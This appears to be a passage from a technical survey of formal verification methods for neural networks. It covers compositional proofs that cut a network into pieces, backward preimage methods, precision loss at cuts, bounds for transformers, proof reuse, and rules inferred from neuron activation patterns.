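| Network | Layers | Neurons | Pieces | CoVeNN + NS | CoVeNN + αβ | No refinement | NS alone | αβ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE_BASE | 20 | 43,000 | 1 or 2 | 20 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| VAE_WIDE | 20 | 86,000 | 2 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
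| VAE_DEEP | 28 | 44,000 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RESNET6 | 20 | 283,000 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| RESNET12 | 38 | 627,000 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| RESNET18 | 56 | 700,000 | 2 | 18 | 17 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| RESNET36 | 110 | 1,032,000 | 3 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 95 | 59 | 45 | 14 | 11 |

The counts for individual networks and the two α,β-CROWN totals come from the anonymous version that Duong and colleagues submitted to NeurIPS. They repeat the totals of 95, 45 and 14 in their conference slides, and the published abstract gives the same main result, "nearly 7 times more problems" than existing verifiers.

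α,β-CROWN, one of the two baselines, won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2024 (Duong) and again in 2025 (Zhou 2025, *Clip-and-Verify*). Both baselines still failed on every property of the five networks from VAE_WIDE and VAE_DEEP to RESNET36. RESNET36 has only about 706,000 parameters, but a verifier must bound more than a million neurons because each convolutional layer reuses the same few weights across the whole image.

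Refinement helped some networks much more than others. It raised the total from 3 to 20 on VAE_BASE and from 0 to 19 on VAE_WIDE. On both, CoVeNN tightened more than 80 per cent of the neurons at the cut, reducing their ranges by an average of 31 and 21 per cent respectively. On RESNET18, refinement doubled the total from 9 to 18, although it tightened only about 6 per cent of the neurons, by about 5 per cent. Evidently, a small improvement can be enough when the coarse box only just fails.

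On RESNET12 and RESNET36, refinement proved no additional properties. All 13 proofs for RESNET36, the largest network, came from the coarse boxes, so memory had been the obstacle for those properties, and cutting the network was enough to remove it. CoVeNN averaged about half a round of refinement per property on RESNET36, even though seven properties remained unproved. It probably ran out of time on most of these well before the fourth round.

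The choice of underlying verifier mattered little on the ResNets but a lot on the first two autoencoders. Duong and colleagues found that several of α,β-CROWN's optimizations don't support transposed convolutions, the layers that enlarge the code back into an image. They conjecture that better support would close much of the gap, and acknowledge that they didn't tune α,β-CROWN as its developers would.

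### How much the comparison shows

The factor of seven depends heavily on the choice of networks. Duong and colleagues considered the competition's test sets too easy and looked for problems that existing tools couldn't solve, which they found mostly by building networks too large for the baselines' memory. On RESNET6, which fits in memory, CoVeNN made no cut and proved as many properties as the verifier it used. Without RESNET6, CoVeNN would have proved 84 properties and NeuralSAT 3. A test set with more small networks would have brought the ratio closer to 1. The results are good evidence that cutting a network can get around a memory limit, but the ratio is a poor guide to results on other networks.

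A larger GPU would presumably let the baselines solve some of these problems whole, but using ordinary memory instead did not help. Duong and colleagues also tried the two verifiers on the CPU of a machine with 128 gigabytes of RAM, on problems that had exhausted the GPU's memory. Either the operating system killed the run or a single pass to compute bounds took more than 30 minutes.

The evaluation also doesn't measure how many proofs are lost when a network is cut. In a separate test with ten properties per network, CoVeNN with NeuralSAT matched NeuralSAT alone on ResNets with 3, 6 and 9 residual blocks (the repeating units of these networks), proving 6, 5 and 9 properties. It also proved 7, 8 and 6 properties on networks with 12, 18 and 36 blocks, where both baselines ran out of memory. The match on the smaller networks is weak evidence that cutting loses no proofs, because CoVeNN probably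 left them whole, as it did with RESNET6. A direct test would force CoVeNN to cut a network that the verifier can also handle whole, then compare the results.

Of the 140 properties, 98 were proved by at least one tool or setting, and the other 42 are unresolved. Because none is known to be false, the test couldn't have exposed a false proof or shown the drawback of a tool that answers only "proved" or "unknown". In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN found violations in about 35 per cent of the main-track problems, and CoVeNN would have returned "unknown" on all of these. A user could partly make up for this by first running a quick search for counterexamples on the whole network, since running a network takes far less memory than bounding it.

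### Working backward from the output

CoVeNN chooses which neurons to tighten by the width of their intervals. This doesn't account for which bounds the next piece needs, so CoVeNN may spend time on bounds that don't affect the proof. A backward method starts from what the second piece needs. It looks for the set W, the weakest condition on that piece's input that ensures the guarantee G. This set is called the preimage of G. If the second piece is the whole network, W is the weakest assumption on the network's input.

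Because W is usually too complicated to compute exactly, practical methods look for a simpler region inside it. Equivalently, a method can find a region that contains every value leading to a bad output, so everything outside that region is safe.

*Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation* (Dathathri, Gao and Murray, 2019) computes such regions one layer at a time, using Craig's interpolation theorem from logic. If two formulas A and B contradict each other, the theorem guarantees a third formula, the interpolant, that follows from A, contradicts B, and mentions only the variables that A and B share. Geometrically, an interpolant is a region that contains everything in one set and nothing in another. Many regions may qualify, and the method looks for one with a simple shape.

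To find the inputs that may lead to a bad output, the method first samples some inputs that lead to good outputs and records the values they produce at every layer. It then works back from the output:

1. At the last layer, it takes the set of all values that the layer maps to a bad output.
2. It finds a simple region that contains this whole set and excludes the values recorded from the good samples.
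3. That region becomes the target for the layer before, and the method repeats the step there until it reaches the input.

A suitable region always exists. The good samples lead to good outputs, so their values at the last layer can't be in the set that leads to bad outputs. The region found there excludes those values, so the samples' values one layer earlier can't lead into it, and the same argument applies at each step back. The final region contains every input that leads to a bad output and none of the good samples. Without the samples, the region could grow to include all possible inputs, which would be correct but useless.

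The small network in the previous section illustrates this at a cut. Its outputs satisfy y₁ > y₂ exactly when n₁₁ > 0.4n₁₂, so the bad values are those with n₁₁ ≤ 0.4n₁₂. Suppose the good samples produced the corners of the tilted square, (1, 1), (2, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 2). The region n₁₁ ≤ 0.5n₁₂ contains all the bad values, since neither neuron is ever negative, and excludes all four samples, so its complement, n₁₁ > 0.5n₁₂, can serve as the intermediate condition. To prove the first contract, a verifier must bound n₁₁ − 0.5n₁₂, which on the given inputs equals 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ and is never less than 0.5. The box from the forward proof wouldn't establish this condition, because it includes the point (1, 2), where n₁₁ = 0.5n₁₂. A backward condition can relate neurons to one another, and proving the first contract may then require a method that tracks those relations.

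The algorithm finds each region by guessing and checking. It samples points from both sets, separates the two groups with flat boundaries, and uses a solver to check whether the resulting region contains all of the first set and none of the second. If the solver finds a counterexample, the algorithm adds it to the samples and tries again. Each boundary rules out everything on one side of it based on a few points. L\* lacks this kind of generalization at a real-valued cut. The solver's checks take most of the time. Working one layer at a time makes each check smaller. Dathathri and colleagues also run a forward pass first to bound each neuron, which limits the space in which the two sets have to be separated.

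They demonstrated the method on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons, trained to classify points in the plane by quadrant. They used 150 samples to compute a union of five straight-sided regions that contains every input the network assigns to the third quadrant, and 50 samples to compute a union of two regions that contains only such inputs. The two unions nearly coincide, and they show areas near the border of the third and fourth quadrants that the network misclassifies, although it was right on 99.65 per cent of held-out points.

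In their main experiments, Dathathri and colleagues extracted simple control rules from networks trained on two simulated control tasks. In one task, cart-pole, a controller balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right, and the extracted rule achieved a perfect score. The method can answer questions that forward bounds can't answer directly, such as which situations make the cart go left. But Dathathri and colleagues recommend ordinary verification for anyone who only wants to check a few simple robustness properties, because their method has to represent and manipulate much more complicated sets.

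### Guessing boxes and checking them

A simpler way to find a safe set of inputs is to guess boxes and check each one with a verifier. PreBoxes, the tool Liu, Liu and Chen present in *Synthesizing Boxes Preconditions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), works this way. Given an output property and a bounded range of inputs, it returns a union of boxes on which the verifier has proved the property, and it is designed to cover as much of the range as possible.

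PreBoxes first adds layers to the network so that it has a single output, which is positive when the property holds and negative when it doesn't. It then divides the input range into smaller boxes, either by splitting each dimension evenly or by cutting out a small cube around a known counterexample. It samples points along the edges of each box and runs the network on them. One negative result shows that the property fails somewhere in the box. If every result is positive, the box becomes a candidate, on the reasoning that a region of violations inside a box often reaches its boundary.

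That reasoning can fail, because a small pocket of violations may lie entirely within the box. PreBoxes therefore passes every candidate to a verifier, after merging neighbouring candidates into larger boxes to reduce the number of checks. It keeps the boxes that the verifier proves, and can split the others and try them again. Although PreBoxes starts from an output property, it only runs the network forward and calls an ordinary verifier, without propagating anything backward. This lets it handle networks with activation functions other than ReLU and properties that combine several conditions with "and" and "or".

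Liu and colleagues tested PreBoxes on more than 20 networks with 23 properties, including ACAS Xu and cart-pole. They report that it generally covered more of the input range than three existing methods. They also say that earlier work on ACAS Xu fixed some of the five inputs in advance, while PreBoxes let all of them vary. *LEVIS*, by Chehade, Li and colleagues, addresses the related problem of finding input regions that contain no adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a network gets wrong.

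PreBoxes could in principle supply the intermediate condition for a cut by treating the values there as inputs to the second piece, but the number of dimensions makes this difficult. Splitting each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into four parts gives 1,024 boxes. An average layer of RESNET36 has more than 9,000 neurons, and splitting just 100 of them in two would give 2¹⁰⁰ boxes. A union of boxes is also an awkward guarantee for the first piece, because a proof would have to show that every output lands in one of the boxes, though not always the same one.

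### What each direction needs and returns

| | CoVeNN | Symbolic interpolation | PreBoxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | an assumption on the input | a set of outputs | an output property and a bounded input range |
| Also needs | a verifier that reports its bounds | sample inputs, a solver and forward bounds | a verifier |
| Shape of the condition | one box at each cut | a union of flat-sided regions at each layer | a union of boxes at the input |
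| Contract it establishes first | the first piece guarantees the condition | the second piece can rely on the condition | the whole network can rely on the condition |
| Final answer | "proved" or "unknown" | a region that contains, or lies inside, the set of inputs leading to the chosen outputs | boxes on which the property holds |

Backward methods can also show that a property is false. If a region contains only inputs that lead to bad outputs and overlaps the assumption A, any point in the overlap is a counterexample. CoVeNN's boxes can't show that a property is false because they are overapproximations.

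A box computed forward from A can be reused with any output property, while a region computed backward from G can be reused with any input assumption. Reusing backward regions looks more valuable for local robustness, because each new image changes A but there is only one possible guarantee per class. So far, though, the evidence from larger networks is for the forward method. Dathathri et al. and Liu et al. worked mainly with small control networks, where describing a whole preimage is much easier than it would be for an image classifier.

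Combining CoVeNN with a backward pass might avoid some of the difficulty. CoVeNN needs only an indication of which bounds on its current box the next piece depends on, not a description of all of W. In the small network, two of the four bounds were enough for the proof. Even a rough backward pass could help CoVeNN find such bounds and tighten them first, instead of starting with the widest ones.

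## Why composed guarantees lose precision, and where a network can be cut

CoVeNN can't prove a property, however long it runs, if the smallest box around the values at a cut includes a point that leads to a bad output. Slightly widening the input range of the small example network causes this, even though the property is still true.

### A true property that no box at the cut can prove

The part of the example network before the cut computes n₁₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and n₁₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). In the first proof, x₁ was between 1 and 2 and x₂ was between −1 and 0. Suppose x₂ can now go up to 0.3.

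The property y₁ > y₂ still holds. Both first-layer ReLUs stay active on these inputs, so the expression inside n₂₁, which is 0.5n₁₁ − 0.2n₁₂, equals 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂. Its smallest value is 0.09, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.3. The expression inside n₂₂ equals −0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ and never exceeds −0.22, so n₂₂ is 0. So y₁ is at least 0.09 and y₂ is at most −0.09.

The smallest box at the cut is now [0.7, 3] × [0, 2.3], which contains the point (0.7, 2.3). At that point the two expressions are 0.35 − 0.46 = −0.11 and −0.35 + 0.23 = −0.12, so both neurons and both outputs are 0, and the second contract fails. No input produces this point, because n₁₁ = 0.7 requires x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.3, which make n₁₂ = 1.3. The box gives the correct range for each neuron but includes combinations of values that cannot occur together.

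One extra fact repairs the proof. On these inputs n₁₂ − n₁₁ = 2x₂, which is at most 0.6, so the first piece also guarantees n₁₂ ≤ n₁₁ + 0.6. A verifier can prove this by treating the difference as one more output of the first piece. With the relation added to the box, the second contract holds:

0.5n₁₁ − 0.2n₁₂ ≥ 0.5n₁₁ − 0.2(n₁₁ + 0.6) = 0.3n₁₁ − 0.12 ≥ 0.09.

Similarly, the expression inside n₂₂ is at most −0.4n₁₁ + 0.06, which is at most −0.22. The repaired condition gives exactly the true bounds, although it still contains most of the unreachable points. The box has an area of 5.29, of which the network can reach 2.6. The new relation removes only a corner of area 0.5, but that corner contained every point that made the proof fail.

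The box proves the property only while the upper limit on x₂ is below 1/7. The property is true for any limit below 3/7, and the box together with the relation proves it over that whole range. An engineer could also keep plain boxes and divide the inputs, which is practical here because there are only two. Splitting the range of x₁ into three equal parts gives boxes that all prove the property, but two equal parts aren't quite enough.

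### How the excess grows from cut to cut

The unreachable points in each box become inputs to the analysis of the next piece, which adds more unreachable points. For example, suppose every layer of a ten-layer network replaces two values u and v with 0.5(u − v) and 0.5(u + v), and its biases keep all the ReLUs active. Each layer then rotates the set of possible values by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a factor of √2. If each input to the network can move by r in either direction, each of its final outputs can move by only r/32.

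With a box after every layer, the computed ranges never shrink, because each new value can apparently move by 0.5r + 0.5r = r. The final ranges are therefore 32 times too wide. A single cut after the fifth layer makes them twice too wide, if the verifier is exact within each piece. A single cut after the fourth layer loses no precision, because the set of values there is an upright square, which a box fits exactly. The loss therefore depends on where the cuts are as well as how many there are. It can also grow with the width of the layers, since one badly placed cut between layers that turn n values in this way can make the final ranges up to n times too wide.

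Verifiers lose precision in a similar way on trained layers, which aren't pure rotations, even inside one piece. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) analyses methods that bound a network one operation at a time, such as linear bound propagation. These methods add up the worst cases of all the operations, but different operations may reach their worst cases at different inputs, so the total can be much larger than the true worst case. The overestimate appears in the curved part of a function, which a straight-line approximation misses. For the variance of a list of 768 numbers, a quantity that language models compute constantly, bounding each number separately makes the bound on this part 767 times too large.

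Ataei tested the prediction on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, by bounding the curved part of a single block's response to a change in one token. Over 132 test cases, the theory predicted bounds between 33 and 722 times too large, with a median of 140. The bounds from CROWN, the method at the core of α,β-CROWN, were close to the predicted ones but somewhat looser. These ratios cover only the curved part, which is small when the input changes very little. But the test involved no cuts, so boxes at cuts would add further loss.

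### Shapes that keep more information

A condition with a richer shape than a box can keep relations between neurons. The table compares four shapes on the widened example.

| Shape | What it records | Size for n neurons | Lower bound on y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| box | a range for each neuron | 2n numbers | 0, so the proof fails |
| box with differences | also a range for nᵢ − nⱼ for every pair | about n² numbers | 0.09 |
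| zonotope | each neuron as a linear function of shared unknowns | n numbers per unknown | 0.09 |
| polyhedron | any set of linear inequalities | no fixed limit | 0.09 |

A zonotope describes all the neurons with the same few unknowns, each between −1 and 1. In the example, x₁ = 1.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = −0.35 + 0.65e₂, so

n₁₁ = 1.85 + 0.5e₁ − 0.65e₂ and n₁₂ = 1.15 + 0.5e₁ + 0.65e₂.

Both formulas use the same values of e₁ and e₂, which preserves the relation between the neurons. Linear layers transform a zonotope without losing precision. A ReLU that could be either active or inactive usually adds a new unknown, so the description grows with depth. Zonotopes are convenient at a cut because each one is a box of unknowns followed by a linear map. An engineer can place that map in front of the second piece and give the result to an ordinary verifier, which then only has to handle a box as input.

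General polyhedra are the most precise of these shapes, but the number of inequalities can grow exponentially as the set passes through ReLU layers, so tools use restricted versions. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) compared several shapes on small image classifiers. On one network, a restricted form of polyhedra took about eight times as long as zonotopes and 9.5 times as long as boxes, and the paper left it out of its main experiments. Zonotopes were often worth the modest extra time. For an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, zonotopes proved 54 per cent of 750,000 queries in 5,071 seconds, compared with 13 per cent in 4,328 seconds for boxes.

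A condition doesn't need to include every relation between the values at the cut. The second piece of the example depends on n₁₁ and n₁₂ mainly through 0.5n₁₁ − 0.2n₁₂, so a single bound on that expression would recover most of the lost precision. More generally, the weights just after a cut show which combinations of values matter, and we could require the first piece to guarantee bounds on those combinations.

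### Choosing where to cut

Bounding those combinations amounts to moving the cut. Suppose the cut in the example goes after the linear part of the second hidden layer, just before its ReLUs. The smallest box there is [0.09, 1.3] × [−1.4, −0.22], so after the ReLUs n₂₁ is at least 0.09 and n₂₂ is 0. A plain box is therefore enough at this cut, although it failed half a layer earlier.

This illustrates why CoVeNN tends to cut late. The verifier tracks relations through more layers before the box discards them, and unreachable points then have fewer layers in which they can reduce precision. But a later cut makes the first piece larger, and a cut at the very end would save no memory. Using few pieces helps for the same reason, but each piece then needs more memory.

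Narrow cuts make richer shapes practical. Bounding the difference between every pair of values takes 9,900 one-sided bounds at a cut of 100 values and about 81 million at a cut of 9,000, which is about the average layer width in the largest network CoVeNN handled.

Skip connections rule out many places to cut a network, because everything after a cut must depend on the input only through the values at the cut. A residual block adds its input to the result of some further layers, so it outputs x + F(x). A cut through the middle of F misses the copy of x that goes around it. The condition at the cut can include both x and the values inside F, but it then covers more values, and a box, which bounds each value separately, loses the relation between them. For example, if F(x) = −0.5x and x lies between −1 and 1, the block's output lies between −0.5 and 0.5. From separate ranges for x and F(x),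 a verifier would conclude only that it lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The natural cuts are therefore between blocks, where the two paths have joined.

### Cuts in a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. These lists form the residual stream. Each block computes an update from the stream and adds it, first with attention heads, which combine information from different positions, and then with a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which treats each position separately. For GPT-2, Ataei writes the two steps for position j as

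x′ⱼ = xⱼ + Σₕ yⱼ⁽ʰ⁾ and x″ⱼ = x′ⱼ + MLP(LN(x′ⱼ)).

Here yⱼ⁽ʰ⁾ is the output of head h, and LN is layer normalization, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size. The heads also receive inputs rescaled in this way.

Every head and every MLP has a skip connection around it and adds its output to the residual stream. The natural cuts are between these additions, and each must include the whole stream. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 numbers per token at every depth, so a cut has 15,360 values for a prompt of 20 tokens and 768,000 for a prompt of 1,000. The stream has no narrower point in the middle, like the code in an autoencoder. A head works internally with lists of only 64 numbers, but the whole stream would still bypass a cut through the head.

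The condition has to cover many positions because later attention heads can use any of them. In GPT-2, each position draws only on itself and earlier ones, so a change to one word leaves the values at all earlier positions fixed, which reduces somewhat what the condition has to cover. After the last attention step, the prediction of the next token depends only on the final position, so a condition there has to cover just 768 values for a prompt of any length, but only one MLP and the output layer remain after that cut.

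Attention also makes it harder to bound the piece after a cut. A head computes each token's weight by multiplying a list of numbers from the current position, called the query, by a list from that token, called the key. When both vary, giving them separate ranges loses any relation between them. If a number q in the query always equals the matching number k in the key, and both lie between −1 and 1, then qk lies between 0 and 1, but separate ranges allow −1. Ataei proves that finding the exact worst case for a single head is NP-hard when the query varies and the tokens lie in boxes, even with two tokens. If the query is fixed, an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. A cut that puts boxes on the stream before an attention layer therefore creates the NP-hard case whenever the current position can change.

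Approximate bounds for an attention head can be good when the changes are tiny. Ataei measured them on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using five short prompts and letting five tokens vary. When each token could move by 0.1 per cent of its vector's length, CROWN typically overestimated a head's worst case by about 8 per cent of the output's true range. At 1 per cent, the overestimate was more than twice that range. The corresponding errors for Ataei's own method were 1 and 10 per cent. That method tracks products of the varying values in one large matrix. It took 22 seconds on a typical head with five tokens and 382 seconds with thirteen, while CROWN took about 0.02 seconds or less with five.

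Layer normalization limits this growth. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which carries a separate polynomial zonotope for each token through BERT-tiny and GPT-2, uses the fact that the squares of d normalized numbers add up to d. No number can exceed √(d − 1) in size before the layer's learned rescaling, however loose the earlier bounds were. For GPT-2 small, the limit is about 28. A typical normalized number has a size of about 1, so the limit stops the bounds from exploding but is probably too loose to prove much by itself.

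### What verifiers have proved about transformers

The table shows how far recent work has got.

| Work | Transformers | What the method bounds | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNN-COMP 2026 | two vision models with 2 and 3 layers, up to 76,000 parameters | the whole network, for small changes to an image | α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties |
| BuFFeT, 2026 | text classifiers with 1 to 6 layers, including TinyBERT | the whole network, for changes to one word | it certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could |
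| Ataei, 2026 | GPT-2 small, with 12 blocks | one attention head at a time | bounds several times tighter than CROWN's on typical heads |

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) presents a tool called BuFFeT. An earlier verifier bounded each product in the attention scores from below with one fixed plane, though a second plane is equally valid. BuFFeT takes a weighted average of the two planes and uses gradient search to find good weights for each product. In the case above, where q = k, the fixed plane alone gives a lower bound of −3, and equal weights give −1. The true minimum is 0.

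The tests covered ten models with 140 tasks each and measured the largest change to one word for which each method could prove that the classification stays the same. BuFFeT did about as well as the earlier method on one-layer models. Its advantage grew with depth, reaching a factor of 3.6 on some tasks with six-layer models. This fits the idea that small losses of precision in each layer compound.

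Some of these networks leave out an operation that is hard to bound. The competition's vision transformers use batch normalization instead of layer normalization, and Kaulen and colleagues report that the networks' designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow. All of BuFFeT's models except TinyBERT use a normalization that omits the variance, for which Ataei found the factor of 767. None of the three results is a proof built from contracts for successive pieces. Ataei lists certification through several layers as future work.

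### Training networks that are easier to verify

How much precision a proof loses depends partly on the network. A neuron is stable over a set of inputs if its ReLU is always active or always inactive on that set. A proof loses no precision at stable neurons and doesn't need to split them. Certified training encourages stability by computing bounds during training and penalizing the network when those bounds are too loose to prove the right answer.

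Tests by Das and colleagues suggest that this can make simple boxes sufficient. On CIFAR-10, boxes proved 13 per cent of the queries for the ordinarily trained network and 14 per cent for one trained against attacks but without proved bounds. For two networks with certified training, they proved 83 and 99 per cent, and on the second they did slightly better than zonotopes. The comparison is imperfect because the networks had different sizes and some of the unproved properties may have been false. But zonotopes proved 54 per cent of the queries for the ordinary network, so for at least 41 per cent of the queries there, boxes failed because they lost precision.

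The benefit may not carry over to other kinds of change. The queries altered a few pixels by any amount, and networks from two other certified training methods did so badly on these queries that Das and colleagues dropped those networks from the final evaluation.

Training could also make a network easier to cut. If two modules of a network exchange no values until the output, each can have its own chain of contracts, and a box loses nothing by ignoring relations between the modules until their results meet. In a weight-sparse network, where most weights are zero, each neuron depends on few others, so fewer relations matter. With 10,000 neurons at a cut and ten inputs to each neuron after it, at most 450,000 of the roughly 50 million pairs feed into a common neuron. These are reasons to expect an advantage, but direct evidence from composed proofs would be more convincing.

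Ataei suggests training transformers so that their heads stay within the range where his bounds are accurate, but leaves open how much accuracy the models would lose.

Another option is to verify a smaller substitute for the network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a proof rule with two premises: the property holds for the substitute, and if it holds for the substitute, it holds for the original. The substitute leaves out some neurons and replaces their contribution to the next layer with an interval. This has the same weakness as a box. Leaving out n₁₂ in the widened example replaces −0.2n₁₂ with the interval [−0.46, 0], so the expression inside n₂₁ could again be as low as −0.11. The method can then restore neurons and try again. The paper describes work in progress and has no experiments yet.

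### Reusing proofs

A good condition I can take a lot of work to find, but the contract ⟨I, N₂, G⟩ can be reused for any number of input assumptions. Das and colleagues study this as proof sharing, where I is a box called a template. To make a template, the verifier analyzes a region around an image, takes the resulting box at some layer, and enlarges it while the later layers still provably give the right class. For each new query, the verifier computes a box up to that layer and stops if the box lies inside the template.

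Their cost model estimates the speedup as

S = 1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L).

The speedup from reusing a template depends on the number of layers L, the layer k where the template sits, the share ρ of queries that fit inside it, and the work c of making and checking templates, as a fraction of the normal work. Late cuts are good for precision but save little work through reuse. In a seven-layer network, a template at layer 2 that fits 80 per cent of queries gives a speedup of at most 2.3. At layer 5, even a template that fits every query gives at most 1.4, because most of the work is already done by then.

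Early templates often fail because of unstable neurons. A template has to contain the box of every query it covers, so a neuron that is unstable in any of those queries is also unstable in the template. If different queries make different neurons unstable, the template becomes too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues measured this on twelve networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, using 100 images per network and 1,000 queries per image. On most networks, few queries fitted a first-layer template. The share that fitted generally rose with depth and was usually higher after certified training. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, few queries fitted in the early layers even though many neurons there were stable across queries, so stability is necessary here but not sufficient.

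FastCert tries templates on 200 sample queries per image, then decides where to use them, if at all. The main test had 48 combinations of network, query generator and shape, with 750,000 queries for each. Compared with using no templates, an older strategy with fixed template layers ranged from 14 per cent slower to 1.9 times as fast, and FastCert from 4 per cent slower to 2.1 times as fast. On average, FastCert was 1.13 times as fast as the older strategy. Even in its best case, where nearly 99 per cent of queries fitted a template, the total time only halved. Each template applied to only one image. A condition shared by all images of a class would be far more valuable, but the study didn't test one.

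Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, instead reuse conflicts, which are combinations of active and inactive neurons that can't occur together with a violation. Their method stores a conflict when branch and bound closes a case, then skips that combination in later queries. This is sound if the new query's input set and its set of bad outputs both lie inside the old ones, because a combination ruled out for the larger sets is also ruled out for the smaller ones.

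They added the method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on three tasks:

- To find the largest safe change to an image, a tool tries many sizes of change in turn. Over 1,000 images of handwritten digits, the average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, a speedup of 1.35, and the number solved rose from 160 to 185.
- For a spacecraft docking system, the verifier repeatedly divided the input range when a query timed out. The average time over 491 queries fell from 84 to 44 seconds, a speedup of 1.92.
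- To explain a traffic sign classifier's decisions, a tool looked for a small set of pixels that fixes the answer. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any conflicts to reuse, and for those the average set shrank from 849 to 844 pixels.

Stored conflicts could suit CoVeNN, although nobody appears to have tried the combination. CoVeNN checks the last piece again after each round, with the same output property and a smaller box, so conflicts from a failed attempt remain valid in the next. Conflicts for the earlier pieces wouldn't always carry over. When CoVeNN tightens the bound required at a cut, more outputs count as violations, so a combination that was impossible before may become possible.

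Neither study changes the network between queries. After retraining, a contract's proof still holds only if the weights in its piece stay the same. Das and colleagues note that updates to a network typically change weights in many layers, whereas edits to software tend to be local. Every contract for a changed piece needs a new proof, though the old conditions may still be good guesses. In the widened example, suppose retraining lowers the weight from n₁₁ to n₂₁ from 0.5 to 0.4. The box with the added relation still proves the property, with n₂₁ at least 0.02. If the weight falls to 0.35, the proof fails because the property is no longer true.

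## Reading component rules from neuron activations

CoVeNN and the backward methods calculate an intermediate condition from the input range or the output property. Another approach is to run the network on many inputs, record its hidden neurons' activations, and guess a condition from the patterns. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues proposed this in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) because much of a ReLU network's logic, and perhaps all of it, lies in which neurons are on and which are off. Once those states are fixed, the rest of the computation is linear. Gopinath and colleagues compare the states to the branches an ordinary program takes during a run, which analysts already use to sort a program's behaviour into cases.

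### Patterns, support and minimality

A pattern σ assigns a state, on (active) or off (inactive), to some of the neurons and leaves the others free. If all the assigned neurons belong to one layer, σ is a layer pattern. A pattern and an output property P together give a component rule: every input that puts the assigned neurons into their states in σ leads to an output that satisfies P.

The small network in the earlier sections, the running example of Gopinath and colleagues, has a simple rule of this kind: if n₂₁ is on and n₂₂ is off, then y₁ > y₂. The outputs are y₁ = n₂₁ − n₂₂ and y₂ = −y₁, so y₁ then equals n₂₁, which is positive, and y₂ is negative.

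The support of a pattern is the probability that an input satisfies it. In practice, researchers estimate it by counting the inputs in a data set that satisfy the pattern. A pattern is minimal if removing the condition on any one of its neurons makes the rule false. Patterns with fewer conditions usually have more support, so minimal patterns are more useful.

Whether the pattern in the example is minimal depends on which values the rule has to cover. For inputs to the whole network, "n₂₁ on" is enough, because the two neurons are never on together. Neuron n₂₁ is on only when 0.5n₁₁ > 0.2n₁₂, and n₂₂ only when 0.1n₁₂ > 0.5n₁₁. A verifier that checks only the piece after the cut cannot use this fact. It must allow for n₂₁ = 1 and n₂₂ = 2, which give y₁ = −1, so the contract for that piece needs both conditions. Gopinath and colleagues define minimality over inputs, so a proof in parts may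 need a longer pattern than their minimal one.

### Which inputs a pattern covers

Gopinath and colleagues prove that if a pattern assigns a state to a neuron and to every neuron that feeds into it, directly or indirectly, the inputs satisfying the pattern form a convex region with flat sides. The expression inside a first-layer ReLU is linear in the input, so fixing that neuron's state adds one linear inequality. A neuron that is on outputs this expression unchanged, and one that is off outputs 0. The expressions inside the second-layer ReLUs are therefore also linear on this region, and fixing their states adds more linear inequalities. The same argument applies to each later layer.

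In the small network, "n₁₁ on, n₁₂ off" means that x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. The inputs that satisfy both conditions form a wedge in the plane. Inside the wedge, the expression in n₂₁ is 0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is positive, and the one in n₂₂ is −0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is negative. So y₁ > y₂ throughout the wedge.

A pattern at a single later layer does not fix the states of the neurons in earlier layers. It covers one convex region for each possible combination of those states, and the union of these regions need not be convex. For example, the small network also satisfies the rule "if n₂₁ is off, then y₁ ≤ y₂". The inputs (7, 3) and (−1, −1) both turn n₂₁ off, but the point halfway between them, (3, 1), turns it on, so the region this rule covers is not convex. In an ACAS Xu network, a pattern at the fifth hidden layer leaves the states of 200 earlier neurons unspecified, so it could cover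 up to 2²⁰⁰ convex regions.

Layer patterns therefore tend to have much more support. Gopinath and colleagues studied a network with ten layers of ten neurons, trained on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digit images. One pattern for the digit 9 fixed all 100 neurons and covered a single training image. A pattern for the digit 0 fixed six neurons in the seventh layer and covered 5,333 images, in a set with about 6,000 images of each digit. New images they drew from a single convex region looked alike, while those drawn from a layer pattern showed the same digit written in different ways.

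Convex regions are easier to turn into statements an engineer can read, because a linear programming solver can find a box of inputs inside one. A related method starts from one input and drops as many of its values as possible while the pattern still provably holds. On an ACAS Xu network, it showed that for one distance and pair of angles, the advice is "clear of conflict" whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. Experts on the system confirmed that this property was valid and new.

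### Starting from one input

Gopinath and colleagues give two ways of finding patterns. The first starts with an input whose output satisfies P, which must be a convex property such as "class 5 has the highest score". The states of all the neurons on that input are its activation signature. The network is a single linear function on all inputs with this signature. P may fail for some of them, but it becomes a linear condition on the input there, and adding that condition to the signature always gives a true rule.

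The method then tries to make the rule more general:

1. A solver checks whether the signature alone implies P. If it doesn't, the method returns the signature together with P.
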